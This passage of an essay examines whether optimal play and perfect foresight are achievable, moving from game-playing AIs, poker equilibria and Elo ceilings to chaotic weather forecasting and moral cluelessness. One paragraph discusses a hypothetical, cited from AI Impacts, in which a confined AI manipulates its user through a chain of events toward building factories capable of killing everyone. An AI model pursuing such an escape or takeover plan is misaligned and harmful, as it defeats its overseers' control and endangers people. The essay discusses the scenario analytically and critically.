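More search did not reliably help. As Husna and Müller raised the number of simulations from 100 to 102,400, the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. In one problem with a single winning move, KataGo was still switching between three losing moves after 200,000 simulations. It estimated White's chance of winning at below 40%, when the true figure was 100%. The network had not learned the exact value of certain moves, and it often favoured a simple capture over a move worth slightly more.

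The results show that a hundred thousand simulations are not always enough to make up for a gap in what the network has learned. But the problems are unusually difficult and are decided by half a point, so we can't tell from them how often KataGo makes a decisive mistake in ordinary games.

### Whole games of Connect Four and Chomp

In small games, a solver can check every move, starting with the first. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) did this for AlphaZero-style agents they trained on Connect Four and Chomp.

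Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. Players take turns picking a square and removing it together with everything below it and to its right. The top left square is poisoned, and whoever takes it loses. The solver gives each position a *Grundy number*. The position with only the poisoned square gets 0. Every other position gets the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that no position one move away has, ignoring the move that takes the poison. A row of two squares gets 1, since the only move that avoids the poison leads to 0. An L of three squares gets 0, since both moves that avoid the poison lead to a row or column of two, which has the number 1. A player facing a 0 loses against perfect play, so a winning move is one that leaves the opponent with a 0.

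On a square board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves an L with two equal arms, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. In the games that Kong and colleagues traced on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, their standard agent found this strategy and never missed a winning move. Rectangular boards have no such simple strategy, and on the 10×11 board only one of the 110 possible first moves wins.

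For each harder game, Kong and colleagues trained three standard agents, which learned only from playing themselves, and three that also received the solver's best moves as examples during training. They then checked 60 games of self-play for each kind of training, as well as a few dozen positions reached by random moves:

| Game | Training | Perfect games | Moves matching the solver | Random positions solved |
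|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Standard | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With solver | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp 9×10 | Standard | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10 | With solver | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11 | Standard | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp 10×11 | With solver | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |

The standard agents got the first move wrong in every game on the rectangular Chomp boards. In Connect Four, they usually made their first mistake within the first two moves, and training with the solver delayed that mistake to about the sixth move. Showing the agent several recent positions instead of only the current one did not help in Chomp.

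The perfect score on the 10×11 board reflects only the first player's moves. In those 60 games the first player never gave away the win, so the second player was always in a lost position and had no best move to find. The same agents failed in 6 of the 35 random positions, so they may be champions without being experts. Even whether they are champions is uncertain, because another opponent might lead them into positions that never came up when they played themselves.

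The Connect Four figures are not comparable with the Alberta error rates either. Kong and colleagues' solver scores a fast win higher than a slow one, so they seem to have counted choosing a slower win as an error, which Haque and colleagues would not have done.

Part of the problem may be how AlphaZero-style agents learn. After each game, the training process labels every position by who won. In Connect Four, the standard agents won from 14% of the positions they would have lost against perfect play, because their opponent later made a mistake. The network then learned from these positions as if they were good. Training with the solver's moves did not fix this in Connect Four, where the figure rose to 17%.

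These agents were far smaller than the strongest engines. The Chomp networks had 9 blocks of layers with 128 channels each, while a version of Leela that Zhou and Riis examined had 30 blocks with 384 channels each. The agents trained on only 7,000 games for each Chomp board and 14,000 for Connect Four. Kong and colleagues report no games against people, so it is unclear whether the agents were superhuman. Larger networks or longer training might bring them closer to perfect play.

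### Nim, where the perfect strategy is easy

Chomp is an *impartial* game, meaning that both players always have the same moves available. The best-known impartial game is Nim. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

A person can learn to play Nim perfectly in a few minutes. The method is to write the heap sizes in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the 8s and 1s columns each contain an odd number of ones. The only winning move is to take the whole heap of 9, which makes every count even.

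Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style agent on this game with five, six and seven heaps. With five heaps, its network learned to tell won positions from lost ones about 90% of the time. With six heaps, it was right a little over 60% of the time. The game with seven heaps has only 645,120 positions, but the network judged them about as well as chance, and its choice of moves was also close to random.

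Zhou and Riis argue that neural networks play Nim badly because they have difficulty learning whether a count is odd or even. Seeing part of a chessboard usually gives some idea of who is winning, but seeing all but one of the heaps in Nim gives none, so the network has no approximate answer to improve on. A method that reaches superhuman strength in chess and Go can therefore do worse than a schoolchild at Nim, which has a much simpler solution.

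### Contradictory evaluations

No solver can check a chess program's moves in the middle of a normal game. But if a program gives different answers to two equivalent questions, at least one answer must be wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) used this to look for errors in Leela.

The researchers compared the program's evaluations of chess positions that must have the same result under perfect play. For example, swapping the colours and mirroring the board makes no difference if the other player is now to move. If there are no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating the board makes no difference either. If a player has only one legal move, the position is worth the same before and after it. The evaluation should also stay about the same after the program plays the move it recommends.

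Leela rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When Leela ran 400 simulations, rotating or reflecting the board changed its rating by more than 0.05 in 20% of 200,000 artificial positions, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%. Large contradictions were even rarer in positions from real games, though some were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because White could now force mate.

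Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. When Fluri and colleagues replaced random sampling with an algorithm that looked for positions with large contradictions, they found up to nine times as many failures. Random tests can therefore measure a program's average performance reasonably well and still miss most of its worst errors. Stockfish also gave contradictory results on every kind of test.

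A contradiction proves that one of the evaluations is wrong, but not which one, and the program may still choose a good move in both positions. Passing the tests proves even less, because a program that rated every position as a draw would never contradict itself but would play badly.

### Opponents trained to beat Go programs

The most direct way to look for a program's worst case is to train an opponent solely to beat it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such opponents against KataGo. The opponents played by the normal rules, but during training and play they could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. They learned only from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, starting with weaker versions of it.

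The first opponent learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers then blocked this strategy and trained a new opponent, which let KataGo build a ring of connected stones and then surrounded it. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring.

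This opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo searched with ten million simulations per move. But it loses to amateurs, and professionals would easily beat it. Since KataGo beats professionals, the three can't be ranked on a single scale of strength. Human experts have since copied the opponent's strategy and used it to beat several superhuman Go programs without a computer's help.

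A player's *exploitability* is the highest average score any opponent can achieve against it, minus the highest achievable against a perfect player. If two perfect Go players alternate colours and draws are impossible, each wins half the games. An opponent that wins 97% of games against KataGo therefore shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. Nobody can calculate the exact figure for a game as large as Go. Training an opponent gives only a minimum, so failing to find one that wins does not prove that a program cannot be exploited.

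KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with such rings to its training games, and the updated program no longer lost to the original opponent. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new opponents against the later versions. One used a variant of the ring strategy to win 56% of games against a network from May 2024, even when that network ran 65,536 simulations per move. Another exploited a new weakness in a network from December 2023. That network would needlessly give away two stones, and the rules against repeating a position then stopped it from recapturing.

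Tseng and colleagues tried two repairs of their own. In the first, KataGo and an opponent trained against each other for nine rounds. The final program beat all the opponents from earlier rounds, but a new opponent, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the program, won 81% of games against it at 512 simulations. The researchers also built a Go program around a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case the old design was to blame, but the ring strategy beat it too. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that plays only equally strong copies of itself gains little from exploring unusual positions.

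The variations in the rings mattered a great deal to the defended programs, although a human can handle all of them about equally easily. Each time, the repaired program had learned to beat the opponents it trained against without learning the general rule that would have protected it from the next one. The tests stop at May 2024, so they don't show how well today's Go programs would defend themselves.

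## Can an optimal player score worse than a superhuman one?

A superhuman program can get better results against people than a perfect player would, even though it makes mistakes that a perfect player avoids. Perfect play guarantees only the best result obtainable against a faultless opponent. In chess that result is probably a draw, and a player can secure a draw without making the game difficult for its opponent.

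### A perfect player that rarely wins

Elo ratings rank chess players by their results against each other. If a win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point, a player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about 0.91 points per game on average. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) calls this an enormous advantage. A player who scores a fraction *s* of the points is rated 400 × log₁₀(s/(1 − s)) points above the opposition.

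Chess enthusiasts have argued online about what rating a perfect player would have. Suppose that chess is a draw with perfect play and that a player has a complete tablebase, covering all 32 pieces. The player takes the quickest win if there is one, and in a drawn position it picks at random among the moves that keep the draw. On the first move, it is as likely to push a rook's pawn one square as to advance a central pawn, since both presumably keep the draw. It goes on giving away small advantages until most of its available moves would lose, and from then on it always finds one that doesn't. It never loses, but it wins only if the opponent makes a decisive mistake, which is less likely when the opponent has the more comfortable position.

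Suppose this player wins 2 games out of 100 against grandmasters and draws the other 98. Its score is 51%, which puts it only about 7 Elo points above them. Stockfish would probably score more than 99% against the same people, which would put it about 800 points above them. If the perfect player also scored 51% against a group of top engines, it would be rated about 7 points above those engines. The same player, playing the same way, would have very different ratings in the two groups.

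Nobody can run this experiment, and the 98% is a guess. It may be too high, because Anderson and colleagues found that even the best players make a fair number of mistakes in positions with six pieces or fewer. The perfect player would win every game in which its opponent made a losing mistake. But it would still be rated lower than Stockfish in games against people if it won less often than Stockfish does.

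### Easy draws and hard draws

Chinook, the checkers program built by Jonathan Schaeffer's team, had this problem in real games. At the US National Open in 1990, it announced a draw by the tenth move in 8 of its 32 games, because its search had already reached solved endings. Two of the opponents later made mistakes and lost. The other six drew quickly, and Schaeffer admits in *Checkers* that Chinook did nothing to make the games difficult for them.

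In another tournament, Chinook had a large advantage but no forced win. It chose so poorly among the drawing moves that within five moves its opponent thought his own position was good enough to refuse a draw. He played on for 90 minutes, although Chinook was following its tables and could not lose. In a match against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, Chinook declined to win a piece because it had calculated that every line led to a draw. Tinsley remarked that "for Chinook one draw is as good as another". Taking the piece would have forced him to find a far from obvious sequence of moves to save the draw.

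The team then gave each drawn position a second score, estimating how favourable it looked. Chinook still ranked moves by their result first and used the second score only to choose between draws. The second score did not measure how hard it would be for the opponent to find the draw. One move might lead to a lasting advantage against which any expert could still draw, and another to a level position with a couple of traps on the way. Schaeffer had no good method for choosing between them.

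The imaginary chess player could improve in a similar way by letting Stockfish choose among the drawing moves. It would still never lose, and against people it should do about as well as Stockfish, or better. A huge number of different players could therefore play perfectly, and some would beat people much more often than others.

Optimality gives even less guidance in a lost position, where no move changes the result against a faultless opponent. LeelaQueenOdds, a version of Leela trained to start without its queen, wins most of its games against strong human players. The same players can easily beat Stockfish when it starts without its queen, although Stockfish is the stronger program in normal games.

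A player that knew its opponent well could go further and deliberately make a losing move, if it was confident the opponent would miss the winning reply. It might then beat this opponent more often than any perfect player could, but it would lose to an opponent that made no mistakes.

### Equilibrium and best response

Rock-paper-scissors shows the same conflict. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the opponent plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. A player who always chooses paper wins 60% of the throws and loses 20%, averaging 0.4 per throw. A player who chooses each option a third of the time averages 0.

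Choosing at random with equal chances is the game's *Nash equilibrium* strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average result against any opponent. Always choosing paper is the *best response* to this opponent, meaning the strategy that earns the most against it. It doesn't have the same guarantee, because an opponent who noticed could switch to scissors and win every throw.

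A player can also compromise by choosing paper on 10% of throws and playing at random on the rest. This earns 0.04 per throw against the opponent who favours rock and loses at most 0.1 per throw to anyone else.

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measured the difference in matches of 1,000 throws between 43 programs, most of them from two competitions held around 2000. The equilibrium player averaged as many wins as losses against the group. The best program, Greenberg, averaged 288 more wins than losses per match. Greenberg predicts the opponent's next throw in several ways, allows for the possibility that the opponent is predicting its throws too, and uses whichever method would have worked best so far.

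No program in the group beat Greenberg by more than about 4 throws per match on average, but a program designed specifically to beat it might win by more. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new opponents against each of the 43 programs, the best of them won by 420 throws on average, compared with 316 for the most successful opponent already in the group.

### What solved poker leaves on the table

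Poker shows how much money an equilibrium strategy can fail to win. In heads-up limit hold'em, two players hold private cards and bet in fixed amounts. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues computed a strategy so close to equilibrium that they call the game "essentially weakly solved".

Their program, Cepheus, repeatedly played through the whole game against itself. At each decision, it tracked how much more another action would have earned, called its *regret*, and gradually shifted towards the actions that would have earned more. The computation used 900 core-years. The best possible opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand against the final strategy. Luck affects each hand so much that someone who played the best counter-strategy at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years could still not show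 with 95% confidence that Cepheus was beatable.

In an extended version of the paper, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) compared what Cepheus won from older programs with what a best response would have won from them. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235.3 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
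| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37.1 |

Cepheus won only about 4% of what it could have won from Hyperborean 2009. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) describes an equilibrium strategy as "defensive" because it uses nothing the player knows about its opponent.

An equilibrium player can still win a good deal from weak poker players. Cepheus won 225 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the weakest fifth of regular visitors to its website and 87 from the strongest fifth. Professionals commonly aim for 50 against a weaker opponent. Many poker mistakes lose money even against an opponent who is not trying to exploit them, whereas in rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium player earns nothing on average, however badly the opponent plays. Nobody has measured how much a strategy tailored to these visitors would have won.

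Exploiting an opponent is risky because a best response based on a wrong model of the opponent can itself be highly exploitable, as *StratFormer* (2026) points out. But Johanson notes that an agent can often gain a lot against a particular opponent while giving up only a little in the worst case. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) discusses methods that exploit weak play without giving up any of the equilibrium guarantee. These methods normally need a known equilibrium, which is not available for larger games such as no-limit hold'em, so the paper guarantees only that the player does no worse than the worst case of its approximate strategy.

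*AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a program that learns to exploit opponents in two very small poker games. In one, it gained most from reckless opponents and very little from cautious ones, who left little to exploit. It lost slightly to the equilibrium strategy in both games.

### Two goals, two optimal players

The chess player with the complete table is optimal if the goal is to get the best result a faultless opponent would allow. It is not optimal if the goal is to score the most points against the grandmasters in a particular tournament, because other ways of choosing among the drawing moves would score more. The player that is optimal for the tournament cannot have a lower expected score than Stockfish, since it could play exactly like Stockfish.

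Finding that player would take both a complete table of chess positions and a good model of how these grandmasters choose their moves. A player that knows little about its opponents may do best to stay close to perfect play, but it still has to choose between equally good moves. Anderson and colleagues mention *speculative play*, in which a player picks the drawing move most likely to lead the opponent into a later mistake. They do not count choosing an easier draw as a mistake.

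### Is there a highest possible rating?

If a strong engine can draw most of its games against a perfect player, the perfect player cannot be rated far above it. For example, if Stockfish drew 90% of these games and lost the rest, the perfect player would score 55% and have a rating only 35 points higher.

Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, predicts that no player will exceed an Elo rating of about 4,000. He argues that chess is a draw with perfect play and that an engine of roughly that strength can always get the draw. The exact number is an estimate, and a reader who extrapolated from engines' draw rates put the limit at 3,700 to 3,800.

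Other extrapolations give much higher figures. A straight line through the draw rates of people and engines reaches 100% at a rating of 5,237. Another extrapolation uses an engine that gained about 66 points for each extra half-move (a move by one player) it searched. If this continued, the engine would reach 6,872 at 80 half-moves and 10,054 at 128, about the length of an average game between computers. There is no good reason to expect the gains to stay constant up to such depths.

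Under certain assumptions, we can also put an upper limit on a perfect player's rating. A player who chooses at random among three sensible moves, at least one of which always keeps the draw, has at least a 1 in 3^40 chance of drawing a 40-move game with a perfect opponent, so the gap between them is at most about 7,750 rating points. If the random player is no better than Magnus Carlsen at his peak of 2,882, the perfect player's rating is at most about 10,600. With games of 64 moves, the limit rises to about 15,200.

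All these calculations treat a rating as a fixed property of a player, but ratings depend on the opponents. Someone could write a long series of programs, each designed to lose to the next, and give the last one an almost arbitrarily high rating. A rating ceiling among ordinary engines would show how much more a player could score against them from the usual starting position, but not how many mistakes they make elsewhere.

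### Draws between top engines

In November 2025 Jouni Uski played two versions of Stockfish against each other in 100-game matches from the normal starting position. With one minute per side and a small time bonus for each move, 98% of the games were draws, and with twice as much time, all were. Uski announced in *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2* that chess was solved, but others on the forum disputed this.

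The result supports the belief that chess is a draw. If White had a forced win, both versions would have missed it in every game. But this is not a proof, since two versions of the same program may well make the same mistakes. The sample is also small. If 3% of such games had a winner, 100 draws in a row would still happen about 5% of the time.

A draw also does not show that the players made no mistakes. One side may have made a losing move that the other failed to exploit. Even if neither side made such a mistake, their moves may have been poor but not bad enough to lose. The random drawing player would also draw nearly all its games, while making moves that any club player would criticise.

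Top engines draw much less often when organisers choose difficult openings for them. According to Chessdom, risky openings are necessary to produce decisive games at this level. In the 2025 Top Chess Engine Championship final (season 28), Stockfish won 36 games, Leela won 21, and only 43 were draws (My TCEC Experience, *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary*, 2025). In April 2026, Stockfish won the next final 59–41 against a newer engine, Reckless (Blass, 2026, in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*).

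The engines play each opening twice, once with each colour. Perfect play would give White the same result both times, so when one engine wins a pair, at least one of the two games must contain a mistake. Stockfish won five of the first ten pairs against Leela in season 28, so at least five of those 20 games contained mistakes. The openings were unusually difficult, so this doesn't give an error rate for normal chess.

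Close results between strong programs can also hide large weaknesses. For years, the best programs at the annual computer poker competition beat each other by tiny margins and seemed to be approaching optimal play. In 2011, researchers found a way to calculate the best response to each program, and discovered that some were far more exploitable than others. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better against Cepheus than the previous year's version did, but its worst-case loss was 65% higher. In chess, nobody can yet calculate the best response to Stockfish, so its draws don't show how often an opponent designed to beat it could win.

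## Can the best action be one that nobody could find?

A complete table of chess positions would show a player every move that keeps the best result. Nobody has such a table for the world, where the action that would turn out best may be one that no agent could identify beforehand. This happens when a small act has large effects that nobody can predict, as it can in a chaotic system such as the weather.

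### How errors grow

Imagine two copies of the atmosphere that differ very slightly today. If the difference is d₀, then after *t* days it will be roughly

d(t) = d₀ × e^(λt)

The number λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, which measures how fast small differences grow. In a chaotic system it is positive. At λ = 0.35 per day, differences double every two days. The formula holds only while the difference is small, because growth stops once the two copies are no more alike than two random days in the same season.

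Suppose forecasters know today's temperatures to within 0.1 °C, the error doubles every two days, and a forecast becomes useless when its error reaches 6.4 °C. That takes six doublings, so the forecast lasts 12 days. Each halving of the initial error adds only two days, so even instruments a thousand times as accurate would add only about 20 days. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes this as a logarithmic return on better measurement.

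### A gesture that wins the lottery

Suppose the delivery driver has a £2 ticket for a lottery draw a year from now. The prize is £10 million, and the ticket has a one-in-ten-million chance of winning. At breakfast, the driver could move a hand in, say, a hundred million slightly different ways. Each movement disturbs the air differently, and the atmosphere amplifies the differences until the weather changes. People then arrive at places at different times, and a year later the lottery balls bounce differently.

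If each movement in effect leads to a separate draw, about ten of them would make the ticket win. The chance that none of them would do so is about 1 in 22,000. The best action in hindsight that morning is therefore almost certainly one of these hand movements, but the driver cannot tell the winning ones from the rest.

A similar idea appears in stories about AI, including one in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). A confined machine says something to its user, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone of voice, starting a chain of events that ends with factories capable of killing everyone. AI Impacts calls the argument ridiculous, because somewhere along the chain the plan would depend on something that chaos makes unpredictable. This is a good objection to a plan that relies on a single remark, though it applies less to a machine that can keep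 adjusting its plan. The objection also doesn't show that no such remark exists. With enough possible remarks, one may well have the desired effect, but the machine could not know which.

### What unlimited computing power would change

The driver cannot find a winning movement because of missing information about the present, physical limits on measurement, and the computation needed to simulate each movement.

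The missing information includes the state of the air and the plans of everyone the driver might affect. A faster computer cannot supply it, though more sensors could help, with the logarithmic return described above.

Physics also limits how accurate any sensor can be. Heat makes particles jitter, and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out exact knowledge of both a particle's position and its momentum. Suppose the only remaining uncertainty were 10^−10 metres, about the width of an atom. If it doubled every two days, it would reach about a thousand kilometres after 53 doublings, or 106 days. The real time is probably much shorter, because errors at small scales grow faster. Either way, the lottery draw is too far off to predict.

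Simulating each movement would take an enormous amount of computation, and a simulation that runs more slowly than the world is useless as a forecast. Vastola's (2020) essay on Laplace's demon, *Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe?*, cites an estimate that simulating the universe's whole history would take about 10^120 operations. The demon is an imaginary intelligence that calculates the future from the position and motion of every particle. Vastola also considers whether quantum mechanics offers a way to avoid growing errors, since the equation for the wave function, which describes a system's complete quantum state, does not amplify them. But no agent inside the universe can observe the wave function directly, and measurements disturb it.

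Unlimited computing power would remove only one of the three obstacles, the need for computation. An agent that had it could simulate every hand movement from every starting state that fitted its measurements. For a draw a year away, the ticket would win in about one in ten million of these simulations whichever movement the agent tried, so the agent would find no movement better than any other.

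The ticket costs £2 and is worth £1 on average, whatever the driver does with a hand, so anyone who only wants money should not buy it. The best action on the evidence is therefore to finish breakfast and start the deliveries, even though the best action in hindsight would have earned almost £10 million more.

Even someone who knew the right movement might be unable to perform it. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek (2024) imagines God telling you that a wonderful future will follow if you enter a pub at one particular millisecond, and a terrible one if you enter a millisecond later. Nobody can time an arrival that finely, a problem Hájek calls *clumsiness*. A robot could move more precisely than a person, but chaos would amplify any remaining imprecision.

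Hájek also doubts that there is always a fact about what would have happened. "If the driver had waved" leaves open exactly how the driver waved, and different ways of waving lead to different futures. If the world contains real chance, there may be no truth about which ticket would have won even after an exactly specified wave. Some philosophers hold instead that there is always one particular future that would have followed. If Hájek is right, there may be no hindsight-best action in such cases for anyone to find.

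### Lorenz's finite horizon

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that measuring the atmosphere more accurately may not always give forecasters more time, though it does in the simple picture of chaos. Errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system double roughly every three days. Errors in a single cloud double faster, and errors in smaller eddies faster still. The errors also spread upwards, from eddies to clouds to whole weather systems. Lorenz concluded that the time before a forecast fails is finite and "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

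Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, illustrates this with a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes about 10 km wide and ignores any variation inside each box. Suppose its forecasts are accurate for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes brings in smaller weather features, but if errors in these features grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds half as much again, and so on:

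7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

After three halvings, forecasts last just over 13 days, and all further halvings together add less than one day. Only a model with no error could go beyond 14 days.

Nobody has proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, behave like this. Palmer linked the question to the then-open problem of whether these equations always have smooth solutions. In September 2026, an AI system settled that problem by proving that a smooth flow can break down in finite time (OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026)). The proof does not by itself establish a limit on weather forecasts.

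*A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* discusses the objection that Lorenz's model uses equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasises results for a type of turbulence that does not fit them well. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that errors in large weather patterns may often limit forecasts before the tiniest errors have had time to spread to larger scales.

Most estimates of the limit are still close to two weeks or somewhat longer. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week figure to a 1966 report, which found that errors in an early model doubled every five days. It also summarises more recent work, including a study which found that cutting today's initial errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In simulations that assume a perfect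 model, the limit was about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averages over many forecasts can keep some skill for about 23 days.

### Forecasts optimised in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged these limits with GraphCast, a machine-learned model that predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to predict the next six hours, and so on. They ran a forecast for a past date and compared it with the weather that followed. They then calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times.

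They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The error ten days ahead fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, optimised over 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and some skill was still detectable after 33. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the current weather.

No forecaster could have made these forecasts at the time. Like the winning hand movements, the right starting states existed but could only be identified afterwards, once the weather was known. Vonich and Hakim argue that the existence of these states still matters, because if small errors imposed a strict two-week limit, no starting state should lead to accurate forecasts a month ahead.

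Another explanation is that the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's own flaws. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

The follow-up study makes this explanation more plausible. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the later weather. For 36 dates in 2017, this reduced the average error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. Even a correction with only 1,536 adjustable numbers, for a model with 36.7 million, reduced the error on day ten by 71%. A close fit to past weather therefore doesn't prove that anybody has found the true starting state.

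Vonich and Hakim then tried accepting only changes to the starting state that improved both models' forecasts. The resulting starting states reduced GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%, and Pangu-Weather's by 21% instead of 14%. Some of the original improvement therefore seems to carry over to other models, but much of it was probably specific to GraphCast. They now say the new results make their earlier claim of a longer limit less certain.

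Machine-learned models are also poorly suited to testing Lorenz's argument, because they don't reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. Palmer describes an experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made the initial errors a thousand times smaller. The tiny errors then grew very fast in physics-based models but not in Pangu-Weather. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found much the same problem in four newer models that produce probabilistic forecasts.

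In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to training data that leaves out small, fast processes. They tested this on an artificial weather system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A model trained only on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables had a large-scale Lyapunov exponent about an eighth of the true one, but it forecast the slow variables about seven times as accurately as a model trained on everything. Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps showed faster error growth and gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days.

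A learned model can apparently pick up the average effect of small eddies without simulating their errors. This helps explain why such models forecast well, but it makes them weak evidence about how quickly errors grow in the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim had suggested instead that the models lack rapid error growth because small disturbances affect large weather patterns only weakly. The evidence does not yet show which explanation is right. The answer makes little difference to the driver, because a draw a year away is far beyond a forecasting limit of either two weeks or five.

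### Why the climate is easier to predict

Statistics can stay predictable long after single events have become unpredictable. Suppose you take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the part before the decimal point, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. If you repeat this, an error of 0.001 in the starting number doubles at every step, so after ten steps you know almost nothing about the result. Yet for almost every starting number, half of the results over a long run are below 0.5.

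Similarly, nobody can tell the driver whether it will rain on 14 March next year, but weather records show how often it rains in March. Climate models predict such statistics. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that machine-learned climate models can closely reproduce key climate statistics of detailed simulations, even though they are trained on data that leaves out most small-scale processes.

However, Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of some chaotic systems change unpredictably over time. Other systems can settle into several patterns of behaviour, depending on how they start. In such cases, a long record of the past may be a poor guide to the future.

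Probabilities are often enough for a good decision. Weather centres typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and count how many predict an event such as a flood. Palmer describes how relief agencies now send supplies before a disaster if its forecast probability passes a threshold they chose beforehand. If sending supplies early costs £1 million and would prevent £5 million of losses in a flood, the agency should send them whenever the probability of a flood is above 20%. It will sometimes send supplies when no flood follows, but it will do better on average than an agency that waits for certainty.

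### Are we clueless about what is right?

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about *consequentialism*, the view that whether an act is right depends on its consequences. In 2000 James Lenman argued that consequentialism cannot guide us, because we do not know most of the consequences of our acts. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This slightly delays both people and everyone they meet. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is enough to change which child it is. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of the help.

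Greaves argues that these distant effects don't fade away, because the number of people affected grows with each generation, and that random effects don't cancel completely. If an act has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1 unit of value, their total will typically be about 80 units from zero. If helping the old lady is worth 1 unit in itself, the chance that helping turns out better overall is only 50.4%. Greaves therefore agrees with Lenman that we have almost no idea which act will in fact have the best consequences.

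But the effects do cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. If we give both stories the same probability, they cancel out, and the difference in expected value is just the 1 unit we can foresee. The driver's hand movements had equal expected value for the same reason.

Lenman objected that this reasoning relies on a *principle of indifference*, which requires us to give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle can lead to contradictions. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, you could divide the possibilities into red and not red and give red a probability of 1/2, or divide them into ten colours and give red 1/10. Greaves replies that this rules out only the unrestricted use of the principle.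 Medical statistics would be impossible without some reasoning of this kind. The stories about the old lady also come in exact mirror images, so it is clear how to divide them. This seems right in the old lady's case, although Greaves admits that nobody has worked out exactly when the principle is safe to use.

Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) gives a statistical reply to Lenman. Even if we cannot foresee the results of a single act, we can have good evidence that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences. Similarly, we can predict the climate without being able to predict the weather on a particular day.

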